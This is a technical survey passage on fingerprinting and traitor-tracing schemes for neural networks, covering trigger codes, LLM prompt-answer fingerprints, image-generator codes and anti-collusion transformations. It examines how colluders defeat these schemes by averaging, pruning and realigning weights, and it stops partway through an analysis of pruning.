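Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González used triggers as the second mark in their MNIST classifiers, alongside the orthogonal fingerprints in the weights. Their triggers are 1,000 images of random noise. The network must label every image as one of ten digits, and noise has no correct label, so the owner can choose the answers. All copies get the same triggers, but the owner trains each copy to give different answers. A user's code is the list of answers his copy gives.

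The table shows a made-up code with four triggers. Users 1 and 2 have averaged their copies, and the last column shows how the mixed copy answers.

| Trigger | User 1's answer | User 2's answer | User 3's answer | Mixed copy of users 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The owner draws the answers from a ten-symbol version of the Tardos code, in which a match on a rare answer again counts for more than a match on a common one.

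An earlier scheme for federated learning gave each user separate triggers. The owner needs about six queries to confirm a user, because each answer has a one in ten chance of matching by accident, so six accidental matches have a chance of one in a million. Checking 100 users this way takes about 600 queries. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González used shared triggers and needed only 18 queries on average, because each answer is evidence for or against every user at once. If nobody has altered the leaked copy, an owner using separate triggers can rule out a user at the first wrong answer, which takes about 1.1 queries for an innocent user. Checking all 100 users would then take about 116 queries, which is still about six times as many as with shared triggers.

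The number of queries matters because each one reveals a trigger to whoever runs the service. The operator could then retrain the model to answer that trigger at random, making it useless to the owner. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González therefore have the owner stop as soon as she has enough evidence. After each answer, she calculates how much more likely each user's new score would be if the user were a colluder than if the user were innocent, and multiplies that ratio by the user's earlier ones. She accuses a user whose product reaches a million, and clears the model when every user's product is below one in a thousand. Clearing an unrelated model took 226 queries on average with the better of two settings, many more than catching a single leaker.

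### Why averaging is harder to trace in the answers

Averaging the weights also averages the scores that the owner computes from them, but it doesn't average the model's answers, because a network isn't linear. Many of its neurons give no output until their input passes a threshold.

Suppose that a copy gives a marked answer only if

$$\max(0,\ a-1.5) + \max(0,\ b-1.5)$$

is greater than zero, where *a* and *b* are two of its weights. User 1's copy has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, and user 2's has *a* = 0 and *b* = 2. Both copies give the marked answer, but they have stored it in different places. In the averaged copy, both weights are 1, the sum is zero, and the answer is gone, even though the colluders agreed on it.

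This breaks the marking assumption. To measure how often this happens, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González count the triggers on which the mixed copy's answer matches none of the colluders' codes. If $\hat y_i$ is its answer to trigger $i$, and $Y_i$ the set of the colluders' answers to that trigger, the marking assumption violation rate over $T$ triggers is

$$\text{MAV} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\,[\,\hat y_i \notin Y_i\,],$$

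where the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. In the made-up example, the mixed copy answers 6 to trigger 4, which neither colluder's code contains, so the rate is 25%. Such an answer lowers both colluders' scores and may raise an innocent user's.

### The proof of concept on MNIST

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González measured the violation rate in their 100 copies. They also fine-tuned the mixed copies for ten epochs on images held back from training, or set 80% of the filter weights to zero.

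| Change to the copy | One user | Two colluders | Six colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or averaging only | 0.0% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning as well | 2.3% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Pruning as well | 19.0% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

The rate hardly changes between two and six colluders, but this understates the damage that larger groups do. If all ten digits are equally common in the codes, a random answer matches at least one of two colluders 19% of the time and at least one of six 47% of the time. Some of the answers that count as obeying the assumption for six colluders therefore match only by chance.

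The owner could make up for the lost triggers by using more triggers. The researchers sampled 2,500 groups of six and also tried pruning and fine-tuning, but found no group that escaped. The trigger mark lowered average accuracy only from 97.64% to 97.52%.

The method depended on all copies starting training from the same random weights. When the researchers used different starting weights, they could no longer trace colluders. The method also depended on triggers that looked nothing like digits. When the researchers used real digits as triggers, the averaged copies tended to go back to the correct answer, which all the copies had learned from the ordinary training data. Noise images avoid this problem, but someone running a digit-reading service could easily spot them and refuse to answer. Digits with faint noise added were a workable compromise.

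### Federated learning makes the marks fragile

In 2024 the same two researchers applied the scheme to federated learning in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*. They divided 52,500 MNIST images among 100 clients. In each round, the server averaged the updates from ten clients and applied the result to all 100 copies of the model. It then trained each copy on the shared triggers with that client's answers.

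The copies learned their triggers almost perfectly, and the server could identify any client who leaked an unaltered copy. Collusion between clients almost completely defeated this identification. The table shows how often the server failed to identify any member of a colluding group, across 500 random groups.

| Change to the copy | One client | Two colluders | Six colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or averaging only | 0% | 99.4% | 100% |
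| Fine-tuning as well | 84.2% | 87.6% | 100% |
| Pruning as well | 71.8% | 82.4% | 100% |

The researchers suspected that each copy had stored its triggers in a few weak neurons. Traces of clients' codes in the shared updates constantly disturb the neurons that matter for recognising digits, so the triggers may end up in the remaining neurons. In support of this, they found that far fewer neurons in one layer responded noticeably to the triggers than in copies trained separately. Giving each client separate triggers didn't help.

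Their remedy was dropout, a common technique that switches off a random share of the neurons, here a fifth, at each training step. This keeps the network's response to a trigger from depending on only a few neurons. With dropout, the server identified at least one colluder in every group using fewer than half of the triggers, even after the colluders had pruned the mixed copy. For six colluders and a pruned copy, it needed 97 queries on average. Embedding the codes less often in the later rounds saved computing time but raised the average to 140.

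Federated clients can also leak a copy before training ends. The researchers therefore wanted the codes to work by the time the shared model passed about 86% accuracy, the most a client could reach on its own. They met this target, but with a small network on an easy task.

### BlackCATT

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that dropout no longer protected against collusion in larger networks, so they designed BlackCATT for them. A server again embeds the codes and holds every client's copy, so it can try out collusions during training and correct the copies that fail.

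When the server embeds client $j$'s code, it picks five other clients at random. For each of them, it averages the two copies and tests the mixture on the triggers. It then adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_j^{\text{CA}} = \sum_{m} \min\big(\mathrm{CE}(W_j,\ \theta_{\{j,m\}}),\ \mathrm{CE}(W_m,\ \theta_{\{j,m\}})\big), \qquad \theta_{\{j,m\}} = \tfrac12(\theta_j + \theta_m).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the weights of client $j$'s copy, and $W_j$ is the set of triggers paired with that client's answers. CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a model's answers are from the prescribed ones. Because the penalty takes the minimum, it is small if the mixture gives either client's answers, and training moves the mixture toward whichever answers it is already closer to. Training therefore directly reduces the violation rate.

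BlackCATT also adjusts the triggers. After each round of embedding, the server changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss over all copies:

$$x \leftarrow x - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \sum_j L_j\Big).$$

(The paper prints a plus sign, which would raise the loss.) No pixel may end up more than 64 brightness levels from its original value. After several hundred rounds, small differences between the copies are enough to change their answers to the triggers, so the server doesn't have to change the weights as much.

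The copies need to stay similar because they all receive the same updates. ResNet18, one of the two networks tested, has batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them to a standard mean and spread. If the copies drift apart, the same rescaling no longer suits them all, and an update that improves one copy can harm another. The server therefore runs each copy on ordinary pictures and applies a penalty if its answers differ from those of a model with the average weights of all the copies. The pictures need no labels and don't have to relate to the task. The researchers used 500 paintings, and the choice of pictures made little difference.

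### How well BlackCATT traces colluders

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues ran their main tests with 20 clients, ten of whom took part in each round, and 250 triggers. They used two networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, and two sets of small colour photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). They set the threshold so that the theoretical chance of accusing any particular innocent client was at most one in a million.

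The table gives the miss rate, the share of 100 random groups in which the server used all the triggers and still identified nobody. The triggers keep changing during training, so the version the server uses also matters.

| Network and round of the leak | Accuracy | Two colluders, final triggers | Two colluders, triggers from the round of the leak | Five colluders, triggers from the round of the leak |
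|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10, round 250 | 86.5% | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10, round 500 | 87.5% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10, round 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, round 250 | 68.9% | 72% | 8% | 82% |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, round 500 | 69.4% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, round 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

By the last round, the server identified at least one client in every pair it tested. Against five colluders, it succeeded every time with ResNet18 but less than half the time with VGG16. The two settings differ in both the network and the number of possible answers, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the gap. Finding no misses in 100 groups is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

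Ordinary embedding without BlackCATT's additions identified single leakers about as well as BlackCATT did, but failed against groups of colluders. BlackCATT worked nearly as well when colluders took whole layers at random from different copies, although it was trained only against averages of two copies.

Colluders who also pruned and fine-tuned the mixed copy were harder to catch. They fine-tuned it for five epochs on their combined training data, so larger groups had more data for removing the code. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues report that the server would still probably identify at least one member of a group of up to three with CIFAR-10 and up to four with CIFAR-100. Heavier pruning raised the miss rate but also lowered accuracy on the main task.

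Early leaks are a more serious weakness. Two clients who averaged their VGG16 copies at round 250 always escaped the final triggers, and their model was only about one percentage point less accurate than the finished one. The server can reduce the risk by keeping old versions of the triggers. The triggers from round 250 cut the miss rate for such a leak from 72% to 8% for ResNet18, but they still missed 63% of pairs for VGG16. Since the server won't know when the leak happened, it would have to try several versions, which takes more queries.

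Adjusting the triggers five times per round instead of once also helps. In the ResNet18 tests, the server could catch half of all pairs by round 125 instead of round 255. For a leak at round 250, the miss rate with the final triggers fell from 72% to 43%, while the model's highest accuracy fell from 70.5% to 69.5%.

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues call a model protected once the server catches half of all pairs. They argue that this is enough to deter colluders, who can't test whether their mixed copy still carries a code. That is a low standard for an owner with only one model to lose, and five colluders with VGG16 copies would still get past it.

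### The risk of accusing an innocent client

The server checks the scores after every query, so an innocent client could cross the threshold at any of 250 checks. With 20 clients and a one-in-a-million risk for each client at each check, the total risk is at most 0.5%. However, this calculation assumes that the triggers are independent of the clients' codes, but BlackCATT adjusts the triggers to suit those codes.

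Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues raised the permitted risk of a false accusation to 10%, because the original setting had produced no false accusations to count. The server then named an innocent client instead of a colluder in at most 4.2% of cases. It also accused someone in 8.4% of tests on 250 unmarked models. Both rates are below 10%, which is reassuring, but the tests can't confirm a risk as small as one in a million.

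In the MNIST experiments, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González needed fewer queries when all the answers were about equally common in the codes. In the larger networks, this setting led to repeated false accusations against particular clients, mainly after someone had pruned and retrained a mixed VGG16 copy. Retraining had removed most of the code and restored the model's natural bias toward certain answers, which happened to resemble those clients' codes. BlackCATT therefore uses less evenly distributed answers.

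BlackCATT also needs a server that everyone trusts, and clients had similar data in all the tests. The triggers start as pure noise, which a service could filter out. Starting from ordinary pictures made the triggers less conspicuous, but raised the violation rate and slightly lowered the model's accuracy.

### Pairs of prompts and answers in language models

A language model can give far more than ten or 100 different answers, so its owner has more freedom in choosing fingerprints. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) train each copy on secret prompt-answer pairs. Each prompt is the beginning of an ordinary English sentence, and the answer is the next token, a word or part of a word.

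A completely random answer is easy to recognise, but training a model to give it distorts the model. Nasery and colleagues instead choose an answer that is unusual but still makes sense. They rank all possible next tokens by the probability the original model assigns them, skip the most likely ones that together account for 80% of the probability, and pick at random from the next three. For a prompt saying that proteins "play a vital role", the marked answer continues "as enzymes in the body".

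With this method, they put 24,576 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. The model's average score on six standard tests fell only slightly. When they used random answers to natural prompts, the score fell sharply beyond 256 pairs.

Many pairs also survived fine-tuning. After two passes through Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, the model still reproduced 77% of 1,024 pairs and over 60% of 8,192. To protect the model's general abilities during embedding, the researchers had repeatedly moved the weights back towards the original model and mixed in ordinary text. Without these measures, 97% of the 1,024 pairs survived, but the average test score was 58.0 instead of 61.1.

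A service can also hide the marks without changing the model by putting a fixed instruction before every user's message. This reduced the share of correct answers from 99% to 55%. When the researchers included such instructions while embedding the marks, the share rose back to 98.5%.

### Giving each pair to a random set of users

If every user's pairs are different, colluders can run their copies side by side and block every marked answer by refusing to respond whenever the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues therefore let users share pairs. The owner creates $M$ pairs and includes each one in each copy with probability $p$. To trace a leak, she tries all $M$ prompts. Whenever she gets the marked answer, she adds one point to every user who has that pair. She then names the user with the most points.

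The method needs the marking assumption only when all the colluders' copies give the same answer, in which case the colluders must give that answer too. This is reasonable because colluders who see three identical answers have no sign that the prompt is a trigger.

Nasery and colleagues tested groups of three colluders among 2,048 users, with $p$ = 0.243. The groups tried giving the most common answer, giving the least common one, refusing when their copies disagreed, and using a strategy the researchers worked out to be the best. The owner identified a colluder almost every time once she had more than 2,048 pairs, or about 500 in each copy.

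Refusing is not the best strategy, as the expected scores for 2,048 pairs show. The calculation assumes that every copy remembers all its pairs.

| What the three colluders do when their copies disagree | Marked answers the owner gets | Average colluder's score | Average innocent user's score | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 29 | 29 | 7 | 9.6 |
| Give the most common answer | 304 | 213 | 74 | 18.5 |
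| Give the least common answer | 885 | 315 | 215 | 7.8 |
| Give about 188 marked answers that only one of them has | 217 | 92 | 53 | 6.2 |

When only one of the three colluders has a pair, each colluder gets a third of a point on average, while an innocent user gets 0.243 points. This difference is so small that revealing the answers to such pairs hides the colluders better than withholding them. But the colluders can't avoid the 29 or so pairs that all three copies share, and these are enough to identify them.

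### The theorem and its limits

Nasery and colleagues prove that if at most $K$ of $N$ users collude and obey the unanimity assumption, the owner can identify at least one of them with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of pairs is

$$M = O\big(2^K K^{K+1} \log(N/\delta)\big).$$

In the proof, $p = 1/(2K)$, so a pair appears in all $K$ colluders' copies with probability $1/(2K)^K$. The owner needs a certain number of these shared pairs, which become extremely rare as the number of colluders grows.

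The proof also shows that $4\cdot 2^K K^{K+1}\ln(2N/\delta)$ pairs are enough. For 2,048 users and a 1% risk of failure, that is about 33,500 pairs for three colluders. Each copy would contain 5,600 of them, which Llama-3.1-8B can hold. For four colluders, each copy would need about 106,000 pairs, more than four times the most that the researchers embedded. The experiment with three colluders worked with far fewer pairs than the theorem requires, so larger groups may also be traceable in practice, but the proof doesn't show this.

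Nasery and colleagues consider large groups of colluders unlikely, because running $K$ copies for every question takes $K$ times as much compute. This applies only if the colluders compare answers. If they average their weights instead, they get a single model that takes no more compute to run than one copy.

The closest evidence on averaging comes from tests in which the researchers merged a marked model with an unmarked one. When the two contributed equally, 61% of the pairs survived a merge with the instruction-tuned version of Llama and 74% survived a merge with the original model. When the marked model contributed a fifth, about 11% survived. If three users average their copies, each contributes a third, so many of the pairs that only one of them has would probably disappear. The pairs that all three share are more likely to survive because all three copies give the same answer, but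 the toy example with two weights shows that they can still disappear.

The researchers left collusion combined with fine-tuning for future work. If three colluders each fine-tuned their copy first and independently lost 23% of their pairs, only 46% of the shared pairs, or about 13 of the 29, would remain in all three copies. The owner would therefore need to start with more pairs.

The scoring rule always returns a user, so she must first check that the model is hers. An unrelated model can give some of the marked answers by chance, because they are sensible answers to the prompts. Nasery and colleagues found that most of the unmarked models they examined gave a marked answer with a probability well below 10%, and that ten prompts separated marked from unmarked models fairly well.

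### Later marks for language models

More recent schemes reduce the work of marking each copy or make the mark harder to remove. In *CLMTracing*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) trained code-writing models to answer ten secret prompts with a string that can differ for each user. They changed only a small share of the weights, choosing ones that mattered for the mark but not for writing code, and added noise during training so that the mark would tolerate small changes. In one model with seven billion weights, 90% of the marks survived fine-tuning on code examples, compared with none when they left out both the weight selection and the noise.

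In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid training the model for each user. They train a separate network once to turn a written description, such as a trigger and a user's identification number, into a small set of changes to the language model's weights. The owner marks each user's copy by adding the changes generated for it. The researchers tested the method on models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

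Both schemes can give every user a different answer to the same trigger, which helps trace a single leaker. But two colluders who compare answers would notice the difference and could refuse to respond. Their copies would then have no marked answer in common that could expose them, unless the owner also assigns some answers to more than one user, as Nasery and colleagues do.

A service can also detect some secret prompts. *CTCC* (2025) warns that triggers made of rare tokens are detectable because they are so improbable as text. Its own trigger is a relation between several messages in a conversation, such as a contradiction between two of the user's statements. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* replaces individual prompts with a whole kind of request, so that any question in French, for example, reveals the mark. Both methods are designed to show who owns a model.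 To trace a leak, they would need a separate code for each user.

Researchers now commonly test whether marks in language models survive merging, but they usually merge the marked model with an unmarked one. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), for example, merges each marked model with an ordinary fine-tuned model in nine proportions. No published test found so far averages the weights of several language models, each marked for a different user. That attack defeated the simpler trigger schemes in image classifiers.

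## Image generators whose copies are made to fail when combined

An image generator can make many different pictures from the same prompt, so its owner can train each user's copy to make every picture very slightly differently, and train a second network to read the user's code from those differences. The owner then needs only a picture that the copy made, without any triggers or access to the model. *Robust Retraining-free GAN Fingerprinting via Personalized Normalization* (Fei, Xia and colleagues, 2023) calls this a box-free check.

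The code has to be in the weights, because users can skip any separate step that marks the finished picture. Kim, Min and colleagues note in *WOUAF* (2023) that users of the open-source generator Stable Diffusion can turn off its built-in marking by disabling one line of the program.

### New copies without retraining

Fernandez and colleagues' Stable Signature method retrains part of the generator for each user. Kim and colleagues estimate that this takes just under a minute per copy, so 100,000 copies could take up to 69 days of computing. Other researchers train the generator once, then make each copy by using the user's code to set a few of the weights.

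Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020), in *Responsible Disclosure of Generative Models Using Scalable Fingerprinting*, introduced this approach for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. A small encoder network turns the user's code $c$ into one number $s_k(c)$ for each channel $k$ of a convolutional layer. The owner multiplies that channel's weights by it:

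$$\widetilde{W}_{i,j,k} = s_k(c)\, W_{i,j,k}.$$

The researchers drew codes at random during training instead of working through a fixed list, so the networks that write and read the codes learned to handle any code. They also penalised the generator if two codes gave different-looking pictures from the same starting noise.

Yu and colleagues used 128-bit codes and recovered 99.1% of the bits from pictures of faces. They measured picture quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is the distance between the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated pictures and from real ones. A lower FID means more realistic pictures. Adding the codes raised it from 9.37 to 11.50, a modest loss of quality.

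Kim and colleagues applied the same kind of scaling to Stable Diffusion, in which a denoising network turns random noise and the user's prompt into a compressed picture and a decoder turns that into pixels. They scaled only the decoder's weights to embed a 32-bit code, and recovered 99% of its bits. The FID was 24.42, against 24.48 for the unmarked model, and making each new copy took less than a second. With a 128-bit code, they recovered 97% of the bits in the better of two versions and 94% in the other.

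Fei and colleagues' 2023 method adds a new layer near the end of a GAN instead of scaling its existing weights. The layer multiplies each channel of the data passing through it by one number and adds another. Two small networks compute these numbers from the user's code. Making a new copy takes a few hundred milliseconds.

### The normalisation module

For their 2026 method, Fei and colleagues expanded that layer into a three-part module and put it just before the last layer of Stable Diffusion 2's decoder. If $F^{(0)}$ is the data entering the module, in 128 channels, the output is

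$$F^{(2)} = \mathrm{Conv}_2\big(\gamma \cdot \mathrm{Conv}_1(F^{(0)}) + \beta\big).$$

The first convolution mixes the 128 channels at each point of the picture. The module then scales each result by its own number in $\gamma$ and shifts it by its own number in $\beta$. The second convolution mixes the channels again. Two small networks compute $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the user's 48-bit code. The two convolutions, like the rest of the generator, start out the same for every user.

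The researchers trained all the parts together. At each step, they drew a random code, compressed a real photograph with the generator's own compression, and rebuilt it with the marked decoder. A third network then predicted the code from the rebuilt photograph. The training loss combines the damage to the photograph, the errors in the predicted code, and a term meant to help the code survive later changes to the weights. In 70% of cases, the researchers also blurred, cropped, compressed or otherwise altered the rebuilt photograph before the third network read it, so that the code would survive ordinary editing. The owner keeps the networks that write and read the codes.

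Fei and colleagues tested 32 random codes with 1,000 pictures each. They recovered 99.57% of the bits on prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, which is about one wrong bit in every five pictures. Across four datasets, the figure ranged from 99.46% to 99.61%. Fingerprinting raised the FID on COCO only from 23.26 to 24.03, and added 11 milliseconds to the 4.8 seconds it took to generate a picture. Two related models for editing pictures use the same decoder, so the researchers could fingerprint them without further training.

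### What averaging does to codes in pictures

The codes in pictures are as vulnerable to the averaging attack as the codes in weights. When Fernandez and colleagues averaged two copies made with Stable Signature, the new model's pictures kept every bit that the two users' codes shared, and the remaining bits came out at random. *AquaLoRA* (2024), which marks the denoising network instead of the decoder, gives nearly the same result. The extracted bit was a 1 in 97% of cases if both users had a 1, in 4% if both had a 0, and in about half if they differed. Both methods therefore satisfy the marking assumption, although nobody designed them to.

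Two random 48-bit codes agree in about 24 places. The extracted code matches both colluders in those places and matches each of them by chance in about half of the other 24, so each colluder matches about 36 of the 48 bits, or 75%. Fei and colleagues require 41 matches, so the owner would usually identify no one.

They present their method as the first for image generators that deals with collusion. However, Fernandez and colleagues had already described the attack and suggested using tracing codes. In *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios*, Lei, Gai and colleagues (2025) had also listed collusion among the attacks they wanted their method to prevent. Their method hides the user's code in the random noise from which a picture starts. They trained the decoder to turn marked noise into a normal picture and unmarked noise into a ruined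 one, so a user can't avoid the code by supplying his own noise.

### A transformation that only averaging reveals

Fei and colleagues try to make the averaged model worthless. Before delivering a copy, the owner applies an "anti-collusion transformation" to the module. She reorders its channels, rescales them and flips some of their signs. These changes differ for each user but cancel out within each copy.

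An example with two neurons shows how this works. Each neuron multiplies the input $x$ by a first weight. The next layer multiplies each result by a second weight and adds the two products. If both the first and second weights are 3 and −1, the output is $3 \times 3x + (-1)\times(-1)x = 10x$. The table shows three ways to disguise these weights and what happens if a user averages each disguised copy with the original.

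| Copy | First weights | Second weights | Output | Output after averaging with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 10*x* | 10*x* |
| Neurons in the other order | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 10*x* | 2*x* |
| First neuron rescaled by 3 | 9, −1 | 1, −1 | 10*x* | 13*x* |
| Signs flipped | −3, 1 | −3, 1 | 10*x* | 0 |

Every copy gives the same output on its own. The average gives the wrong output because it combines weights that no longer have the same role. In the second row, for example, averaging the neuron with weight 3 and the neuron with weight −1 produces two neurons with weight 1.

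In the real module, the owner also has to adjust $\gamma$ and $\beta$. If she multiplies channel $i$'s weights in the first convolution by $a_i$, its weights in the second by $b_i$, its scale by $g_i$ and its shift by $h_i$, the output stays the same as long as

$$a_i\, b_i\, g_i = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad b_i\, h_i = 1.$$

She can choose $a_i$ and $b_i$ at random for each user and calculate the other two. Sign flips are the special case in which all four numbers are 1 or −1. Any two users have very similar values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ without the transformation, but with it the similarity is close to zero on average.

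### What happened to the mixed copies

For each of several methods, Fei and colleagues averaged 20 random pairs of copies. For the last column, they set the threshold so that only one in 10,000 claims against an uninvolved user would succeed.

| Method | FID of the averaged model | Bits matching each colluder | Pictures the owner can attribute to a named colluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised normalisation (2023) | 24.19 | 76% | 53% |
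| Stable Signature | 23.82 | 75% | 41% |
| WOUAF | 23.65 | 75–77% | 47% |
| AquaLoRA | 27.79 | 71% | 45% |
| New module without the transformation | 23.55 | 75% | 47% |
| New module with the transformation | 79.51 | 75–76% | 47% |

Averaging did not hurt the pictures from the earlier methods. Without the transformation, it slightly improved those from the new module, lowering the FID from 24.03 to 23.55 (lower is better). With the transformation, averaging raised the FID to 79.51, compared with 95.9 when the researchers replaced the module's weights with random numbers. The transformation did not make the colluders' codes any easier to read.

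Adding more colluders didn't restore the pictures. The researchers checked this using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely a picture matches a reference, in decibels. At 30 decibels, a pixel is typically wrong by about 3% of the full brightness range, and at 11 decibels by about 28%.

| Colluders | Picture quality, three earlier methods | Picture quality with the transformation | Bits matching each colluder, with the transformation |
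|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30–31 dB | 12.6 dB | 77% |
| 5 | 30–31 dB | 11.8 dB | 71% |
| 10 | 30–31 dB | 11.4 dB | 62% |
| 20 | 30–31 dB | 11.0 dB | 59% |

Colluders can't escape by mixing in only a little of a second copy, because even a 10% share caused severe damage. Each of the three disguises (reordering, rescaling and flipping signs) was also effective alone. With any one of them, averaging two users' copies gave an FID between 62 and 76 on ImageNet prompts, compared with about 25 for a single copy.

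The researchers tried three other ways of combining two copies: picking each weight at random from one copy or the other, keeping whichever weight was larger in absolute value, and taking the root mean square of the two. All three gave pictures that scored only 5 to 6 decibels. The root mean square is not a fair test because, as the paper defines it, it would turn every negative weight positive and ruin even two identical copies. Fei and colleagues report no results for these three strategies without the transformation, so the figures don't show how much of the damage the transformation caused.

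### Whether colluders could realign their copies first

The attack would work again if the colluders could undo the differences between their copies before averaging. Fei and colleagues consider colluders who know the method but not the secret keys behind each user's transformation. With 128 channels, there are 128! possible orders and $2^{256}$ patterns of signs, or about $10^{292}$ combinations, even without counting the rescaling. Fei and colleagues conclude that colluders could never try them all, but didn't test any method of realigning the copies.

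The paper's calculation rules out blind guessing, but colluders can see all the weights in their copies. A shuffled pack of cards has about $10^{68}$ possible orders, yet anyone who can see the cards can sort it. Similarly, because the two convolutions were identical in every copy before the owner disguised them, the weights still contain a good deal of information about which channels correspond. The paper's theorem treats realignment as guesswork, so it doesn't cover colluders who use that information.

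The paper describes the keys as computed from the user's ID, but its security analysis assumes that they are private. A user who knows his ID and the formula can work out his own key, so the owner would have to combine the ID with a secret of her own.

### Related defences against model merging

Research on preventing model merging gives some evidence about realignment. Developers often merge models that specialise in different tasks by adding together the changes that training made to each model's weights. This works only if the models started from the same original. A company that publishes a specialised model may want to stop others from merging it into their own models, and several groups have proposed ways to do so since 2025.

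*Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) introduces PaRaMS, which also reorders neurons and rescales weights so that the changes cancel out. It chooses the order that moves the weights as far as possible from their original values. *Model Unmerging* (2025) introduces MergeLock, which changes the attention layers, the layers that relate parts of the input to one another. It multiplies their weights by secret matrices that also cancel out.

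Other methods intervene during training. MergeGuard, from *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025), first trains the model to spread its ability evenly across many weights, then offsets some of them so they clash with another model's. Merging usually scales each model's changes up or down, so *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) aims to train a model that works well with its changes at full strength and badly at any other strength. Unlike the earlier disguises, which need the full set of weights, this method can also protect a small add-on that its developer publishes separately.

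Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* that realigning a protected model before merging can undo most of these defences. They merged eight image classifiers, one of them protected, and measured accuracy on the protected model's task. The table gives averages over the eight tasks.

| Defence | Accuracy after merging | Accuracy after realigning and merging |
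|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | – |
| PaRaMS | 5.5% | 66.4% |
| MergeLock | 5.1% | 66.4% |
| MergeBarrier, a similar disguise that also alters some layers | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| MergeGuard | 34.0% | 50.6% |
| Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning | 4.6% | 27.4% |

Combining several disguises hardly helped. With Qwen2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, realignment restored the average score to 47–49% for the three disguises, compared with 49% for an unprotected merge.

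The last row shows Guo and colleagues' own proposal. They train the attention weights to move further from the public original before disguising them, which lowers the model's accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points when used alone. It was the most resistant to attack, but they tested it only against their own attack.

These results don't carry over directly to the image generators, because Guo and colleagues' attack depends on a public original and Fei and colleagues' module has no public version. But colluders can compare their copies with each other instead, so the results are a good reason to test realignment before relying on the transformation.

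A defence against merging doesn't automatically prevent collusion between users of the same model. If the owner trains one protected model and then makes small changes to mark each copy, all the copies have the same protection, so averaging them preserves both the protection and the model's abilities. To stop colluders, the owner has to disguise each copy differently, as Fei and colleagues do.

### Preventing a usable copy or naming the colluders

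Fei and colleagues give two reasons for not using tracing codes. The codes identify colluders only after the colluders have made a working model, and they need more bits than a picture can hold. The second reason is strong for larger groups of colluders. The shortest proven Tardos code for five colluders among 1,000 users has about 8,200 bits, while Kim and colleagues were already losing accuracy at 128 bits. The transformation needs no extra bits, and the owner doesn't have to guess how many users will collude.

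However, 48 random bits may be enough to trace two colluders. If the bits on which they differ change at random from picture to picture, the owner can compare several pictures to find the bits that stay the same, which should number about 24. An innocent user would match all of them with a probability of about 1 in 17 million, so false matches would be rare even among 10,000 users. With three colluders, only about 12 bits would stay the same, and two or three innocent users out of 10,000 would match them all. Fei and colleagues attribute each picture separately and didn't test this method.

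The owner could use both defences. If the colluders realigned their copies, she would still have whatever evidence the codes provide. Fei and colleagues leave the choice of better codes to future work. They estimate that 48 bits could provide codes for up to about 20 million users, with any two codes differing in at least 12 places, but their formula gives only an upper limit, so there may be fewer such codes.

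The transformation also has no effect on colluders who generate the same picture with each copy and combine the pictures instead of the weights. Fernandez and colleagues found that this leaves the same pattern of surviving and random bits as averaging the weights. The method suits people who run a service or publish pictures, but it doesn't give them a single model to pass on.

The transformation also doesn't stop a user from leaking his own copy, which works perfectly. The owner then has only the 48-bit code to rely on. The user can't just delete the module, because without it the FID rises to 185. But he could replace the whole decoder with an unmarked one, and anyone can download the original decoder of Stable Diffusion 2. The method therefore makes most sense for an owner who has never released an unmarked version of her decoder.

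## Whether the code survives pruning

Users prune a model to save memory and, with suitable hardware or software, to make it run faster (*How Pruning Reshapes Features*, 2026). The simplest method, magnitude pruning, sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, on the assumption that they affect the model's answers least. Users often prune a little, retrain the model to recover its accuracy, and repeat. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (2026) describes this cycle as the most effective approach.

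### How much of the code pruning removes

Let $e$ be the part of the averaged weights $w$ that pruning removes, with the removed values in their places and zeros elsewhere. The owner then computes

$$X(w-e) = Xw - Xe,$$

so the extracted fingerprint shifts by $Xe$. The size of the shift depends on how much of the weights' squared size pruning has removed:

$$q = \frac{\lVert e\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

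Because $e$ has the same values as $w$ wherever it isn't zero, it equals $q\,w$ plus a remainder $r$ at right angles to $w$. Therefore

$$X(w-e) = (1-q)\,Xw - Xr.$$

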